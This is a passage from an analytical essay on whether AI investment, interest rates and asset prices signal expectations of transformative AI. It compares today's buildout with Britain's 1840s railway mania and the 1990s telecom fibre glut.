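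US productivity statistics do not yet show such a gain. In *America's Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, Luck cites a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco measure of total factor productivity that removes the effect of working existing staff and equipment harder. This measure grew by only 0.07% in the year to the first quarter of 2026. Executives credit AI with larger gains. In the Richmond Fed's *AI Survey Appendix*, they estimated that it raised their companies' output per worker by an average of 1.8% in 2025 and expected 3.0% in 2026. They may overestimate the effect of their own AI projects, but even their figures suggest a much more gradual change than companies' capital spending does.

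### Why companies might spend too much or too little

The calculation measures what managers believe, and they may all make the same mistake, as telecom companies did when they laid far too much fibre-optic cable in the 1990s.

Competition can also push spending above what the technology justifies. In 1980 Partha Dasgupta and Joseph Stiglitz showed that companies racing for a winner-take-all prize can together invest more than is best for them as a group. Suppose five companies compete for a market worth $500 billion to the winner. If each believes it has a one-in-five chance of winning, each can justify spending up to $100 billion, or $500 billion in total. If each instead believes its chance is two in five, the total rises to $1 trillion, and someone who inferred the size of the market from their budgets would overestimate it by a factor of two.

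To test this objection, Wachter and Wachter repeat the calculation for each company as if its managers expected it to be the only survivor. The implied productivity gain is 2.0-fold for Amazon, 2.5 for Meta, 3.1 for Alphabet, 3.6 for Microsoft and 6.1 for Oracle, so the result does not depend on adding together incompatible plans. But the test cannot distinguish a company that expects AI to be more productive from one that expects to take customers from its rivals. Oracle's figure is probably high partly because it had a small cloud business in 2022 and is trying to catch up.

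Defensive spending causes a similar error. If a company earns $100 billion a year from a product and sees a 20% chance that a rival's AI will destroy that business, it could reasonably spend up to $20 billion a year to protect it. If the spending works, the company keeps its profits but the economy gains nothing. Alphabet and Microsoft both have large businesses that AI could threaten, so some of their capex may be defensive.

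Other biases lead to too little investment. Managers may avoid risky projects that could cost them their jobs, or hold back capacity to keep prices high. Shortages of chips and power can also stop them from building as much as they want. The formula also assumes that the last dollar invested only breaks even, so if managers expect a profit on it, they must expect a productivity gain larger than 2.7-fold. Wachter and Wachter consider their estimate conservative for these reasons. But nobody has measured the net effect of the biases, and the race among these five companies is much easier to observe than excessive caution.

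Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) starts with assumptions about the technology and calculates how much investment would be optimal, whereas Wachter and Wachter take investment as given and infer the beliefs that would justify it. The first part of the model converts investment into effective compute, the second models how that compute automates tasks, and the third determines how automation changes output, consumption and further investment. Users can change the assumptions and run their own scenarios.

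If GATE's optimal investment is far above what companies spend, managers may be underinvesting, or GATE's assumptions may overstate how easy or valuable automation is. The comparison cannot show which explanation is right, but it does show what someone has to believe to call current spending too low. It also avoids circularity, because a forecaster can set GATE's assumptions from research evidence without looking at any company's budget.

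### Why transformative AI should raise interest rates

Market prices reflect the beliefs of a much larger group than the managers of five companies. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (2023), Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argue that the most useful price is the long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rate. People have less reason to save now if they expect to be much richer in 20 years, and no reason to save for later if they expect AI to kill them. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher rates to attract savings.

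A standard formula relates the real rate to expected growth in consumption:

*real interest rate = ρ + g/σ − variance/(2σ²)*

Here ρ measures impatience, including the risk of dying before one can spend the money, g is expected growth, and σ measures how willing people are to move consumption from one year to another. The last term accounts for people saving more as a precaution when the future is uncertain. If σ is 1, ρ is 1% and uncertainty is negligible, growth of 1% a year gives a real rate of 2%. Growth of 30% a year, the level Chow and colleagues use to define transformative AI, gives 31%.

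Real rates are far below that level. In a 2023 post that preceded the paper, Chow and colleagues pointed out that real rates on 30- to 50-year bonds were low. They concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely within those decades or markets were badly underestimating it. In an interview on 31 March 2026, published as Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026), Halperin put the 30-year real rate at 2.75%, the highest in 20 to 25 years but within the normal historical range. He thinks the rise since the pandemic probably has more to do with central banks fighting inflation than with AI.

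Halperin argues that such rates show investors do not confidently expect 30% growth in the near future, though he accepts that rates could not show whether they expect 5% growth. Such rates are also compatible with investors seeing a substantial chance of transformative AI. Suppose a 30-year bond makes a single payment at the end, and investors see a 10% chance that by then AI will have killed them or made them so rich that they hardly need the money. The bond is then worth about 10% less to them, but spread over 30 years this raises the yearly yield by only 0.35 percentage points. A 25% chance raises it by about one point and a 50% chance by 2.3 points. If the 30-year rate would have been 1.8% without AI, a rate of 2.75% would fit a 25% chance. Nobody knows what the rate would have been without AI, so the level of interest rates is good evidence only against investors being nearly certain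 of transformative AI.

The link between growth and interest rates may also be weaker than the formula implies. Chow and colleagues found that higher expected growth went with higher real rates, using inflation-linked bonds and a survey of forecasters covering 89 countries, but their data include no growth rates near 30%. They also discuss cases in which fast growth would leave rates unchanged. If people care mainly about being richer than their neighbours, a boom that enriches everyone gives them no reason to save less. The same is true if AI creates so many desirable new products that people value extra money as much as before. The risk of extinction would still raise rates in both cases.

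Inequality could make interest rates fall even when people expect faster growth. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca. In Maresca's model, AI raises growth from 2% to 11% a year while the risk-free interest rate falls to near zero. In models of this kind, most of the gains go to people who own shares, while the people who buy safe bonds may expect to become poorer because AI reduces the value of their work. They therefore save more, which pushes rates down.

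Wachter and Wachter calculate that two percentage points of extra growth a year would reduce US government debt from about 120% of GDP to about 65% over 30 years. Default would become less likely, so investors would accept a lower yield, which could offset 0.2 to 0.4 points of any rise in rates. In their own model, long-run growth is about 7% a year, but the risk-free rate rises by only about half a point because growth that depends on rare jumps is so uncertain that people keep saving as a precaution. The enormous growth in the companies' capex can therefore be consistent with a bond market that has hardly reacted.

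### Bond yields around model releases

Changes in interest rates may be more informative than their level, because a forecaster can compare yields just before and after news about AI. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2026) examines US government bond yields around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 on which Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. If investors took the releases as signs of faster growth or greater danger, the simple theory predicts that yields would have risen.

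Bond yields fell after AI model releases, by more than 0.1 percentage points at some maturities, and stayed lower for about six weeks. Yields on inflation-linked bonds also fell, so lower expected inflation cannot fully explain the drop. Andrews and Farboodi found the same pattern in the 2025 version of the study, which covered only releases in 2023 and 2024.

To check whether the falls could be due to chance, Andrews and Farboodi drew 5,000 sets of random dates, with the same number in each year as the real releases, and measured how yields moved around those dates. The falls were larger than chance would readily explain within 15 trading days on either side of a release (p = 0.04 after correcting for the number of bonds tested), but not within 30 (p = 0.13).

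They then separated good news about AI progress from bad, using forecasts on the prediction website Metaculus. The median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around the time of 17 releases and later around the time of the other 13. Yields fell mainly around the 17 releases that brought the date forward, and that fall was significant over both windows (p = 0.007 and 0.04). Yields did not clearly change after the other 13. This is the strongest evidence that investors were reacting to AI, because unrelated economic news could explain this pattern only if it coincided with good news about AI in particular.

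The sample is still small, and the windows overlap heavily. Sixteen of the 30 dates were in 2025, so with the longer window, the average trading day that year fell within the windows of more than three releases. Andrews and Farboodi use a regression to separate the overlapping effects, but it works properly only if every release affects yields in the same way. Other events also interfered, such as the collapse of Silicon Valley Bank four days before GPT-4 and the first Claude model came out in March 2023. Removing any one date makes little difference, but removing certain combinations of two or three makes the result statistically insignificant.

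The economist Daniel Björkegren's *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), which built on the earlier version of Andrews and Farboodi's study, found that yields fell around the release of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer, but rose around the release of open-weight models, which anyone can download. All the flagship models in Andrews and Farboodi's main sample were closed, so the combined effect of AI news on interest rates may be smaller than their results suggest. It may also depend on who investors expect to profit.

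The direction of the effect is hard to interpret. In the simplest model, Andrews and Farboodi calculate that each release lowered expected consumption growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome such as extinction or unlimited abundance by 0.098 percentage points. Over 30 releases, that adds up to about 1.5 points of growth or three points of probability. Better AI models seem unlikely to have made investors so much more pessimistic about growth, or so much less worried about extinction.

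Maresca's explanation fits better, since the same news could be good for shareholders and bad for bond buyers. Another possibility is that AI enriches wealthy households, which save a large share of their gains and put some of the money into bonds. A third is that faster growth makes US government debt safer. This has less support, because the price of insurance against a US default did not respond consistently to the releases.

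None of these explanations shows why yields did not rise after bad news. Andrews and Farboodi suggest that the bad news may not have been very bad. Metaculus also asked whether human-level AI would arrive before 2040, and the average forecast rose slightly even around the 13 disappointing releases.

The study is therefore reasonable evidence that bond investors pay attention to AI, but a forecaster cannot convert a change in yields into a change in the expected date of transformative AI. Faster progress could raise yields by making people expect to be richer, or lower them by changing who gets the gains. Companies that borrow to build data centres also push yields up, whether or not their investments succeed.

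### Why stock prices are harder to read

Rising share prices seem like a more natural sign that investors believe in AI, but theory gives no clear prediction. The value of a company's future dividends depends on both their growth and the rate at which investors discount them:

*share price = next year's dividend / (discount rate − dividend growth)*

Faster economic growth raises dividends, but it should also raise interest rates and therefore the discount rate. If σ in the interest-rate formula is 1, each extra point of growth adds one point to the discount rate, and the two effects cancel out. If σ is 0.5, the discount rate rises by two points and share prices fall. Chow and colleagues add that the risk of extinction lowers share prices, so prices might not move even if investors took both the promise and the danger of AI seriously. Andrews and Farboodi found no consistent change around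 model releases in the S&P 500 index of large US companies or in Nvidia's share price.

The share prices of individual companies are also hard to interpret, because investors can expect AI to be transformative without expecting a particular company to profit from it. Competition could pass most of the gains to customers. Conversely, a high price for Nvidia shares might reflect a belief that AI will be an ordinary but very profitable industry.

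Wachter and Wachter use the stock market to estimate how often productivity jumps will occur after 2030. In May 2026, dividends on the S&P 500 were about 1% of share prices. Subtracting that yield from a real discount rate of about 8% implies that investors expect dividends to grow by about 7% a year after inflation. If each jump multiplies productivity by 2.7, a gain of 170%, then a jump needs about a 4% chance of occurring each year to produce that growth on average.

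That 4% is probably too high, because the calculation attributes all dividend growth to AI. If dividends would have grown by 2% a year anyway, the chance falls to 3%. Many companies also return cash to shareholders by buying back shares, which keeps dividends low relative to prices and makes expected growth look faster than it is. The discount rate is also an estimate. If it were 6% instead of 8%, the chance of a jump would fall from about 4% to 3%, even if AI were the only source of dividend growth.

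## Comparing the buildout with Britain's railway boom of the 1840s

Economic historians know enough about Britain's Railway Mania of the 1840s to show what a forecaster watching only investment would have got right and wrong. Railway construction took 7.3% of British GDP in 1847, a much larger share than AI investment has taken so far in the US, where it is around 2% of GDP in 2026.

### From the first lines to the crash

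The Liverpool and Manchester Railway, the first modern passenger line, opened in 1830. By 1835 it was paying shareholders 9–10% a year, when government bonds paid about 3%. Companies built about 60 more railways over the decade, most of them planned during a smaller boom in 1836 and 1837. That boom ended in a crash and the lines cost about twice as much as planned, but many later did well. Odlyzko (2010), in *This time is different*, describes it as a wildly speculative mania that was still profitable for investors. The next group of investors learned from it that a railway boom could look foolish for years and still pay off.

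The larger boom began in 1843, helped by good harvests and low interest rates. By August 1845 the shares of established railways had risen 72%, according to Campbell's index in *Myopic Rationality in a Mania* (2012). New railways needed Parliament's permission to force landowners to sell, so its approvals show how much track the promoters planned to build. The figures below come from *Collective hallucinations and inefficient markets* (Odlyzko, 2010), with investment also shown as a share of Odlyzko's GDP estimates.

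| Year | Miles authorised | Investment, £ millions | Share of GDP | Miles open | Revenue, £ millions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1843 | 91 | 4.8 | 1.0% | 2,044 | 4.5 |
| 1844 | 805 | 5.0 | 1.0% | 2,148 | 5.0 |
| 1845 | 2,700 | 13.1 | 2.4% | 2,441 | 6.1 |
| 1846 | 4,538 | 30.0 | 5.2% | 3,036 | 7.5 |
| 1847 | 1,354 | 43.9 | 7.3% | 3,945 | 8.4 |
| 1848 | 371 | 33.1 | 5.7% | 5,345 | 9.8 |
| 1850 | 8 | 13.1 | 2.5% | 6,621 | 12.7 |

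Investors bought shares in new railways by instalments. They paid a deposit of about 10%, and the company "called" for the rest as it built the line. Paying in instalments magnified both gains and losses. Suppose an investor has paid £5 towards a £50 share. If the price of a fully paid share rises to £55, the investor's stake doubles to £10. If it falls to £40, the stake is worthless and the investor still owes £45.

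Railway share prices peaked on 8 August 1845. They fell that autumn as the potato crop failed, interest rates rose and promoters submitted about 800 new schemes to Parliament. Construction kept growing for two more years, because Parliament had approved the lines and shareholders still owed instalments on their shares. Even in 1850 companies spent as much as they had in 1845, since finishing a line for a small return seemed better than abandoning it. Just over half the miles Parliament authorised between 1844 and 1848 were open by 1852.

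Dividends from established railways rose from 4.4% of the shares' face value in early 1843 to 7.3% in July 1847, then fell to 2.9% by the end of 1850. By April 1850 railway shares had lost two-thirds of their peak value, according to an index in *Dispelling the Myth of the Naive Investor during the British Railway Mania* (Campbell and Turner, 2012).

### What a forecaster would have predicted in 1845

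Railway investment grew 2.6-fold in 1845. Extrapolating that rate would have given £34 million for 1846, close to the actual £30 million. It would have given £90 million for 1847, twice the actual figure, and £236 million for 1848, seven times the actual figure and about 40% of GDP.

Parliament's approvals were a better guide, because they peaked a year before spending did. They were also among the few figures available at the time, since modern historians reconstructed GDP and much of the investment data later. AI companies' purchase commitments are the closest equivalent today. The railway record suggests that commitments can predict the direction of spending for a year or two, but that companies may never build a large part of what they plan.

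Forecasting revenue was harder. Odlyzko calculates the revenue the railways needed to satisfy investors. Enthusiasts expected a network of at least 20,000 miles within a few years, costing about £20,000 a mile, or £400 million in total. A 10% return, which many shareholders hoped for, would have required £40 million of profit a year. If running costs took a third of revenue, the railways needed revenue of £60 million a year by about 1850, but they took in only £15 million in 1852. The required £60 million was ten times their 1845 revenue and more than 10% of GDP.

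Promoters got their revenue forecasts from "traffic takers", who counted the traffic on existing roads and canals and generally assumed that a railway would carry twice as many passengers as the stagecoaches had. By 1845, revenue from the lines planned in the 1830s was within about 5–10% of forecasts made this way, although Odlyzko attributes much of the accuracy to errors that happened to cancel out.

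In the 1840s the method failed, probably because traffic takers working for different lines counted the same travellers. Odlyzko shows the failure by applying the method to the whole country. Stagecoach passengers travelled about 358 million miles in 1834. Doubling that and charging two pence a mile gives about £6 million a year, and goods would have added roughly £3 million. But the traffic takers' estimates for individual lines implied total railway revenue of at least £24 million.

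Anyone who had done this calculation would have known that something was wrong, but it would still have been a poor forecast. The sceptic's estimate of £9 million was more than a third below the £14.4 million that the railways earned in 1851, while investors' hopes were about four times too high. The estimate was too low because the traffic takers' method left out economic growth, and goods traffic in particular grew far more than the method allowed for.

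Modest errors also combined to make returns much lower than promised. The traffic takers had promised profits of about 7% on the planned construction cost. The lines cost about 50% more than planned, revenue was 30–40% lower, and running costs took about half of revenue instead of 40%. Together, these errors reduce a 7% return to about 2.5%.

### Were the investors irrational?

Odlyzko thinks they were, because the necessary figures were public and the calculation required only arithmetic. The science writer Dionysius Lardner published much of the evidence in October 1846, when companies could still have cancelled many lines, but investors ignored it.

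Campbell argues that railway investors were short-sighted rather than irrational. For each of the 417 weeks from 1843 to 1850, he compared the prices of railway shares, relative to their dividends, with those of banks, canals and other companies. Railway shares looked overpriced in 80 of those weeks. They looked overpriced in none once he allowed for the dividend growth companies achieved over the next two years, but in 41 when he allowed for six years of growth.

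This is good evidence that investors could foresee dividends for about two years but not much longer. It is weaker evidence about the boom as a whole, because the test covers established railways that already paid dividends. New lines had no dividends to compare, though Campbell found that investors valued them less highly relative to the capital they had raised. In *‘The Greatest Bubble in History’*, Campbell and Turner (2010) found little support for another rational explanation, that share prices fell because railways became so widespread that their risks affected the whole economy.

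The disagreement is mainly about whether investors should have known better. Either way, share prices in 1845 were no guide to railway profits five years later, so forecasters should be wary of using AI share prices to predict when something a decade away will happen.

Inexperience does not explain the mistake either. Campbell and Turner examined the lists of people who pledged money to new railways and found that women and clergymen, the typical naive investors in popular accounts, pledged only 1.2% of the capital. Merchants pledged 31%, and directors of established railways 15%. The list from the height of the boom includes only people who pledged at least £2,000, so it misses small investors who joined late. Even so, many people who knew the industry risked their own money on it. Members of the committees that promoted new lines had their own money at stake, as today's technology executives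 do, yet they tended to choose railways that did worse in the long run.

### Importance, use, profit and timing

Whether the railway investors were right depends on which question one asks: whether railways were important, whether people used the new lines, whether investors made money, or whether the peak in spending showed when the economic benefits would arrive.

Railways were at least as important as the enthusiasts believed. Promoters wanted 20,000–30,000 miles by about 1851, but the network didn't reach about 24,000 miles until the early 1920s. Revenue also passed the hoped-for £60 million, reaching £109 million in 1905, or 6% of GDP. A forecaster who relied on the promoters' plans would have been roughly right about the network's size, but about 70 years too early.

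Odlyzko says in Transformer's *What happens when the AI bubble bursts?* that hardly any of the lines stood unused and that revenue covered their running costs. But the network grew faster than its traffic at first. Revenue per mile fell by more than a quarter between 1845 and 1848 and did not return to its 1845 level until 1856.

Most investors did badly. Established railway shares returned a total of about 7%, including dividends, over the eight years from 1843 to 1850, compared with 57% for the other companies in Campbell's sample. Someone who bought at the peak in August 1845 had lost 44% by the end of 1850. Krugman (2025), in *Technology Bubbles*, also distinguishes a technology's potential from the profits of the companies that build it.

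The economic benefits are harder to date. Leunig (2006), in *Time is Money*, estimates how much more the same passenger journeys in England and Wales would have cost without railways, including the value of travellers' time. The saving was 5% of GDP in 1865, about half from cheaper fares and half from faster journeys. By 1912 it had reached 14% of GDP, of which 10 points came from time saved. Most of that time was saved by people who would otherwise have walked.

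The estimates exclude freight and depend on uncertain assumptions, such as the price of hiring a private carriage. They also overstate the benefit, because people would have travelled less without railways. Allowing for that reduces the figures to about 3% in 1865 and 6% in 1912. Much of the time saved was leisure, which is not included in GDP, so a forecaster watching national income would have missed part of the benefit.

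The spending peak of 1847 was a fair guide to when fares would fall, but not to the total benefit. Leunig estimates that savings on fares reached about 2.5% of GDP in the early 1850s and stayed near that level for 50 years, while the total benefit kept growing until at least 1912 as more people could afford to travel. Construction also continued after the peak. Odlyzko (2022), in *The railway mania of the 1860s*, finds that a later boom added about as many miles as the one in the 1840s. Steam power as a whole took even longer to have its full effect on British growth. Crafts (2004), in *Steam as a general purpose technology*, estimates that this effect peaked about a century after James Watt's engine.

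Leunig calculates that passenger railways accounted for about a sixth of productivity growth between 1830 and 1865, or only about 0.14 percentage points a year. Even a boom that takes 7% of GDP can therefore add far less to growth than forecasters expect from transformative AI.

### How far the comparison with AI goes

Wachter and Wachter put AI investment in 2026 at 2.4% of GDP. British railway investment was at the same level in 1845, two years before it peaked. We can't use this match to predict when AI spending will peak, but the railway boom shows that investment can triple its share of the economy from that level. Britain's economy also had much less to spare for investment. Railways accounted for half of all British investment in 1847, according to Odlyzko's figures.

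The financing also differs, because railway companies had to collect calls from thousands of individuals, while the largest technology companies can pay for much of their construction from profits. But the AI companies' purchase commitments resemble calls in that both oblige someone to keep paying after expectations have fallen. AI construction could therefore continue for a year or two after investors lose confidence, and a forecaster could mistake that spending for continued optimism.

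How long the assets last is a more important difference. Railway track lasted for decades, and the land beneath it was still valuable a century later. Transformer reports that AI data centres may be useful for only three to five years. Railways could wait 11 years, until 1856, for revenue per mile to recover, but an AI company would have to replace its chips at least twice in that time. The buildings and power equipment last longer, but Bernstein estimates that everything except the computers makes up only about a third of the cost. The economist Carlota Perez argues that data centres are not infrastructure like railways. She compares them to expensive steel plants, because they produce something to sell and rely on the existing internet to reach customers.

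Duplicate routes reduced railway returns. Rival companies built lines between the same towns, and established railways added branches to keep competitors out. A shareholders' inquiry into the York and North Midland Railway found that the lines authorised before 1845 earned 7–8%, while those authorised in 1846 earned almost nothing. Odlyzko gives the inquiry's figure for the lines authorised in 1845 as 4.15%, but Campbell gives it as 0.6%. Odlyzko (2016) thinks central planning would probably have produced an even less efficient network, because most experts of the time misunderstood economic growth.

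AI labs similarly spend billions of dollars training models that do much the same work, but their spare capacity is easier to reuse than a second railway line, which can only carry passengers between the same two towns. A data centre built for one lab can usually run another lab's models, though this helps only if the industry as a whole has enough customers.

### The booms that people forget

Railways are a popular comparison partly because they succeeded. Suppose ten technologies attract enormous investment and four of them transform the economy. People who remember all four successes but only one of the six failures will think heavy investment is followed by success 80% of the time, when the true rate is 40%. The investors of 1845 made a similar mistake when they relied on the one railway boom they had lived through, which had turned out well. The Mania's reputation as a bubble that left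 Britain with a useful network may also be too generous. Harford (2025) asked three historians of the period about this for *Are bubbles good, actually?*, and they were doubtful.

Europe's third-generation (3G) mobile licences are a less favourable comparison. Around 2000, telecom companies paid governments roughly €100 billion for the right to use the radio spectrum. Odlyzko considers the purchases one of the two largest investment disasters of the internet bubble, because demand was never high enough to produce the expected profits. A forecaster who treated those payments as a forecast would have expected mobile internet services to earn huge sums within a few years.

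The example is imperfect, because the money bought licences rather than equipment and the mobile internet did become important later. The expert systems of the 1980s were a clearer disappointment, but investors spent far less on them. To estimate how often heavy investment precedes a transformation, a forecaster would have to choose past booms by the amount spent, before looking at how they turned out.

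## Comparing the buildout with the telecom fibre boom of the 1990s

In the late 1990s more than a dozen US companies built expensive fibre-optic networks because they believed internet traffic was doubling about every 100 days, when it was doubling about once a year. Unlike railway promoters, who had to guess how many people would use lines that did not exist yet, the telecom companies were wrong about traffic their own cables were already carrying.

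### One growth rate, many repetitions

The claim that internet traffic was doubling every 100 days came from UUNet, a subsidiary of the telecom company WorldCom that ran one of the largest internet backbones, the long-distance links between cities. Laser Focus World's *An unsolved mystery* (2003) cites an industry report that traces the claim to a WorldCom press release of February 1997. A white paper from the software company Inktomi quoted UUNet's chief scientist giving the figure, and the US Department of Commerce repeated it in April 1998, relying on Inktomi. Many sources repeated the figure, but Dreazen's *Wildly Optimistic Data Drove Telecoms to Build Fiber Glut* (Wall Street Journal, 2002) found that WorldCom was the only source behind the reports from the Commerce Department and the telecom regulator. In late 2000 James Crowe, who ran the network builder Level 3, was still telling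 financial analysts that traffic doubled every three or four months.

The claim that internet traffic doubled every 100 days had once been true. Coffman and Odlyzko, two researchers at AT&T, estimated in *The size and growth rate of the Internet* (1998) that traffic grew about 100-fold during 1995 and 1996, and that growth then slowed to about 100% a year in 1997. The table compares their later estimates, from *Growth of the Internet* (2001), with the traffic that doubling every 100 days from the end of 1996 would have produced.

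| December | Estimated US backbone traffic, terabytes a month | If traffic had doubled every 100 days |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | 1,500 | 1,500 |
| 1997 | 2,500–4,000 | 19,000 |
| 1998 | 5,000–8,000 | 240,000 |
| 1999 | 10,000–16,000 | 3 million |
| 2000 | 20,000–35,000 | 37 million |

Traffic that doubles every year grows eightfold in three years. The claim that traffic was doubling every 100 days implied 12.6-fold growth in one year and nearly 2,000-fold in three. People often rounded this to tenfold a year, or a thousandfold in three years. If traffic was only doubling each year, a company that planned for thousandfold growth would have built 125 times as much capacity as it needed.

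The traffic estimates have wide ranges because most internet providers kept their figures secret, but simple arithmetic rules out the claim that traffic doubled every three months. The main US backbone carried about 15 terabytes a month at the end of 1994. If traffic had doubled at that rate until the end of 2000, each of the country's 150 million internet users would have needed about 5 megabits a second around the clock. Most connected through modems that could transmit less than a hundredth of that.

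Coffman and Odlyzko also tested the popular belief that users would quickly fill any new capacity. In 1998 the British academic network JANET doubled the capacity of its link to North America. It announced that use of the new capacity had been "brisk", but its statistics showed that traffic had risen by less than a third.

Odlyzko later asked members of a network operators' mailing list whether they had believed the claim of explosive traffic growth, and summarised the replies in *off-topic* (2010). Engineers at large providers had generally realised by the late 1990s that the claim was false, but they did not discuss it publicly. Some felt loyal to colleagues at UUNet, and the claim helped them win money for their own networks. Managers at AT&T's internet division were telling customers that traffic grew tenfold a year until Odlyzko showed them the data at the end of 2000. AI labs have similar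 reasons to repeat high growth figures, so a forecaster should prefer audited accounts to executives' descriptions of demand.

### More strands, and more light in each strand

Builders also applied the internet's supposed growth rate to the whole network. Odlyzko, in *What caused the telecom crash*, points out that at the end of 1997 the internet used only 10% of the bandwidth on US long-distance networks. Voice calls used 45% and were growing by 10% a year, while private data lines and similar services used the other 45% and were growing by 40%. Even with internet traffic doubling every year, total demand by the end of 2001 would be only four times as large:

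*0.45 × 1.1⁴ + 0.45 × 1.4⁴ + 0.10 × 2⁴ = 4.0*

Forecasters could make the same mistake with AI if they assume that total demand for AI chips grows as fast as demand from OpenAI and Anthropic, which use only a small share of the world's AI compute.

Supply grew because companies laid five times as many miles of fibre between 1997 and 2001 and manufacturers found ways to send more data down each strand. A technique called wavelength-division multiplexing splits the light in a strand into many wavelengths, each a separate channel. *Level (3) Communications in 2001*, a Harvard Business School case study (Silverman and Huntsberger, 2001), reports that the equipment could fit 40 channels into a strand in 1998 and nearly 160 by the end of 2000. Each channel also became four times as fast, so the capacity of a strand rose 16-fold in about two years.

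Odlyzko estimates that the capacity of each strand grew about 100-fold over the four years. With five times as much fibre, total potential capacity therefore grew about 500-fold, while demand grew fourfold. Without the better equipment, the extra fibre would have roughly matched the growth in demand, so almost all of the surplus came from the gain in efficiency. People who believed the claim that internet traffic was growing tenfold a year had no reason to worry about a surplus, because that growth would have raised total demand about 1,000-fold, more than the new capacity could carry.

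*Excessive(?) Entry of National Telecom Networks, 1990-2001*, a study of US networks, supports the view that construction alone was not wildly excessive. Many companies leased or swapped strands in one another's cables, so their advertised networks overlapped. The study found too many entrants when it counted these shared routes, but not when it counted only the routes each company owned.

### What the boom cost

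Estimates of the investment differ enormously. Deseret News' *Economy's slump idles 95% of fiber-optic lines* reported that companies spent $35 billion over two years and laid 100 million miles of fibre, counting each strand separately. The software engineer Martin Alderson gives about $2 trillion for 80–90 million miles in *Are we really repeating the telecoms crash with AI datacenters?* The higher figure cannot be the cost of the fibre networks alone, and presumably includes many other kinds of telecom spending. Silverman and Huntsberger put the cost of a typical 18,000-mile network at about $3 billion, and a typical cable held 96 strands, so each mile of strand cost about $1,700. At that price, 85 million miles would have cost around $150 billion.

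Prices collapsed as the networks opened. The price of a standard high-capacity line between New York and Los Angeles fell from $1.8 million a year in 2000 to less than $150,000 in early 2002, according to TeleGeography research reported in *Bandwidth Price Plunge Nearing End?* (Mark, 2002). Telecom companies owed about $650 billion, according to Internet News' *Railroad Shakeout A Precedent For Telecom Companies?* Level 3 alone had $7.3 billion of long-term debt at the end of 2000, against sales of $1.2 billion that year. It survived, although its shares lost more than 95% of their value, but most of the other long-distance data carriers filed for bankruptcy.

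Global Crossing, which built undersea cables, failed even though it correctly assumed that traffic would grow by 100% a year. Odlyzko notes that competitors who expected faster growth entered its market. Its expansion into networks on land also contributed to its collapse. An AI company that forecasts demand correctly could likewise lose money if its rivals build too much because their forecasts are too high.

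There is no single date at which demand caught up with supply. In mid-2001 Coffman and Odlyzko thought that the two might roughly balance within a few years if traffic kept doubling. Wired later reported a continuing glut and a fall of more than 90% in long-distance prices over four years. If each type of traffic had kept growing at its 1997 rate, demand would not have returned to its 1997 share of potential capacity until about 2010. The true date could be later, because internet growth slowed to about 85% in 2002, or earlier on routes where companies had laid less fibre. By 2023 content and cloud companies such as Google and Meta accounted for more than 70% of the bandwidth in use worldwide, according to TeleGeography's *State of the Network 2025*. Much of the eventual demand therefore came from businesses that were small or did not exist during the boom.

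### What the 2.7% figure measured

Writers who compare AI with the fibre boom often say that only 2.7% of the fibre was in use. The figure comes from Dreazen's article, which credits TeleGeography and describes it as the share of installed US fibre "actually being used". The article does not explain the calculation, and other estimates from the period measured several different things:

| Estimate | Share in use | What it compares |
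|---|---|---|
| Silverman and Huntsberger, for 2000 | Under 7% | Strands with equipment to carry signals, out of all strands |
| Merrill Lynch, 2001 | 3% | Average traffic, out of available capacity |
| TeleGeography, 2002 | 2.7% | Fibre in use, out of installed US fibre |
| TeleGeography, 2003 | About 1% | Channels in use, out of all channels the strands could carry |
| The consulting firm RHK, 2003 | 5–15% | Internet traffic, out of fully equipped capacity |

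The 2.7% does not match TeleGeography's own estimate, a few months later, that 10% of fibres carried traffic and 10% of the channels in those fibres were lit, which works out to 1%. It is closer to a figure in another source. WHTop's *TeleGeography Releases Metro Fiber Data* (2002) put business internet connections in the largest US markets at less than 3% of lit long-distance capacity. The two figures may be related, but they measure different things.

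Low use of fibre was also partly deliberate. Digging trenches and laying cable made up more than 70% of the cost of a network, so companies added spare strands while the trench was open. Networks also need reserve capacity for breakdowns and busy periods. Lightwave's *Up and down with the analysts* (2001) reports that average use was about 15% between 1985 and 1990, before the boom. By that standard, Merrill Lynch's figure of 3% meant the networks were about a fifth as busy as normal, which is a severe surplus but much smaller than "97% unused" implies.

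The 2.7% is not comparable with the share of time that AI chips are busy, because an unlit strand of fibre is more like a data-centre site with a power connection and no chips. Leaving such a site idle costs far less than leaving a full data centre idle.

### When efficiency leaves data centres idle

Suppose better methods allow each chip to do *k* times as many tasks, and the price of a task falls in proportion. Whether customers then need more chips or fewer depends on the price elasticity of demand, ε, which is the percentage by which use rises when the price falls by 1%. If elasticity is constant, the number of chips they need changes by this factor:

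*k^(ε − 1)*

When tasks become cheaper, demand for chips grows only if the price elasticity of demand for tasks is above 1. If the cost of a task falls fourfold and elasticity is 1.5, customers buy eight times as many tasks, which requires twice as many chips. If elasticity is 0.5, they buy only twice as many tasks, and half the chips are idle.

Level 3 bet that the price elasticity of demand was 3, so that halving the price would raise traffic eightfold and revenue fourfold. Instead, traffic roughly doubled each year while prices fell by 65–70%, which implies that revenue fell by 30–40% a year. Even if lower prices caused all of the traffic growth, the elasticity was only about 0.6.

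Alderson thinks AI companies are less exposed to this problem because chips are improving more slowly than fibre equipment did. He cites energy efficiency gains of about 40% a year. But his comparison leaves out algorithmic progress, the closest AI equivalent to multiplexing. At the rates in the earlier worked example, better algorithms and cheaper compute together cut the cost of training a model to a given level of capability about eightfold a year, while multiplexing and faster channels improved fibre about threefold a year. The cost of running models may fall at a different rate, but AI companies could still face efficiency gains as large as those that ruined the fibre builders.

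So far, customers have mostly used these gains to buy more and better work. Alderson cites research by Anthropic in which AI agents used about four times as many tokens as ordinary chats, and multi-agent systems used about 15 times as many. This demand depends on models continuing to improve. If they stopped improving but became cheaper to run, customers would eventually run out of useful tasks to give them, and the elasticity would fall.

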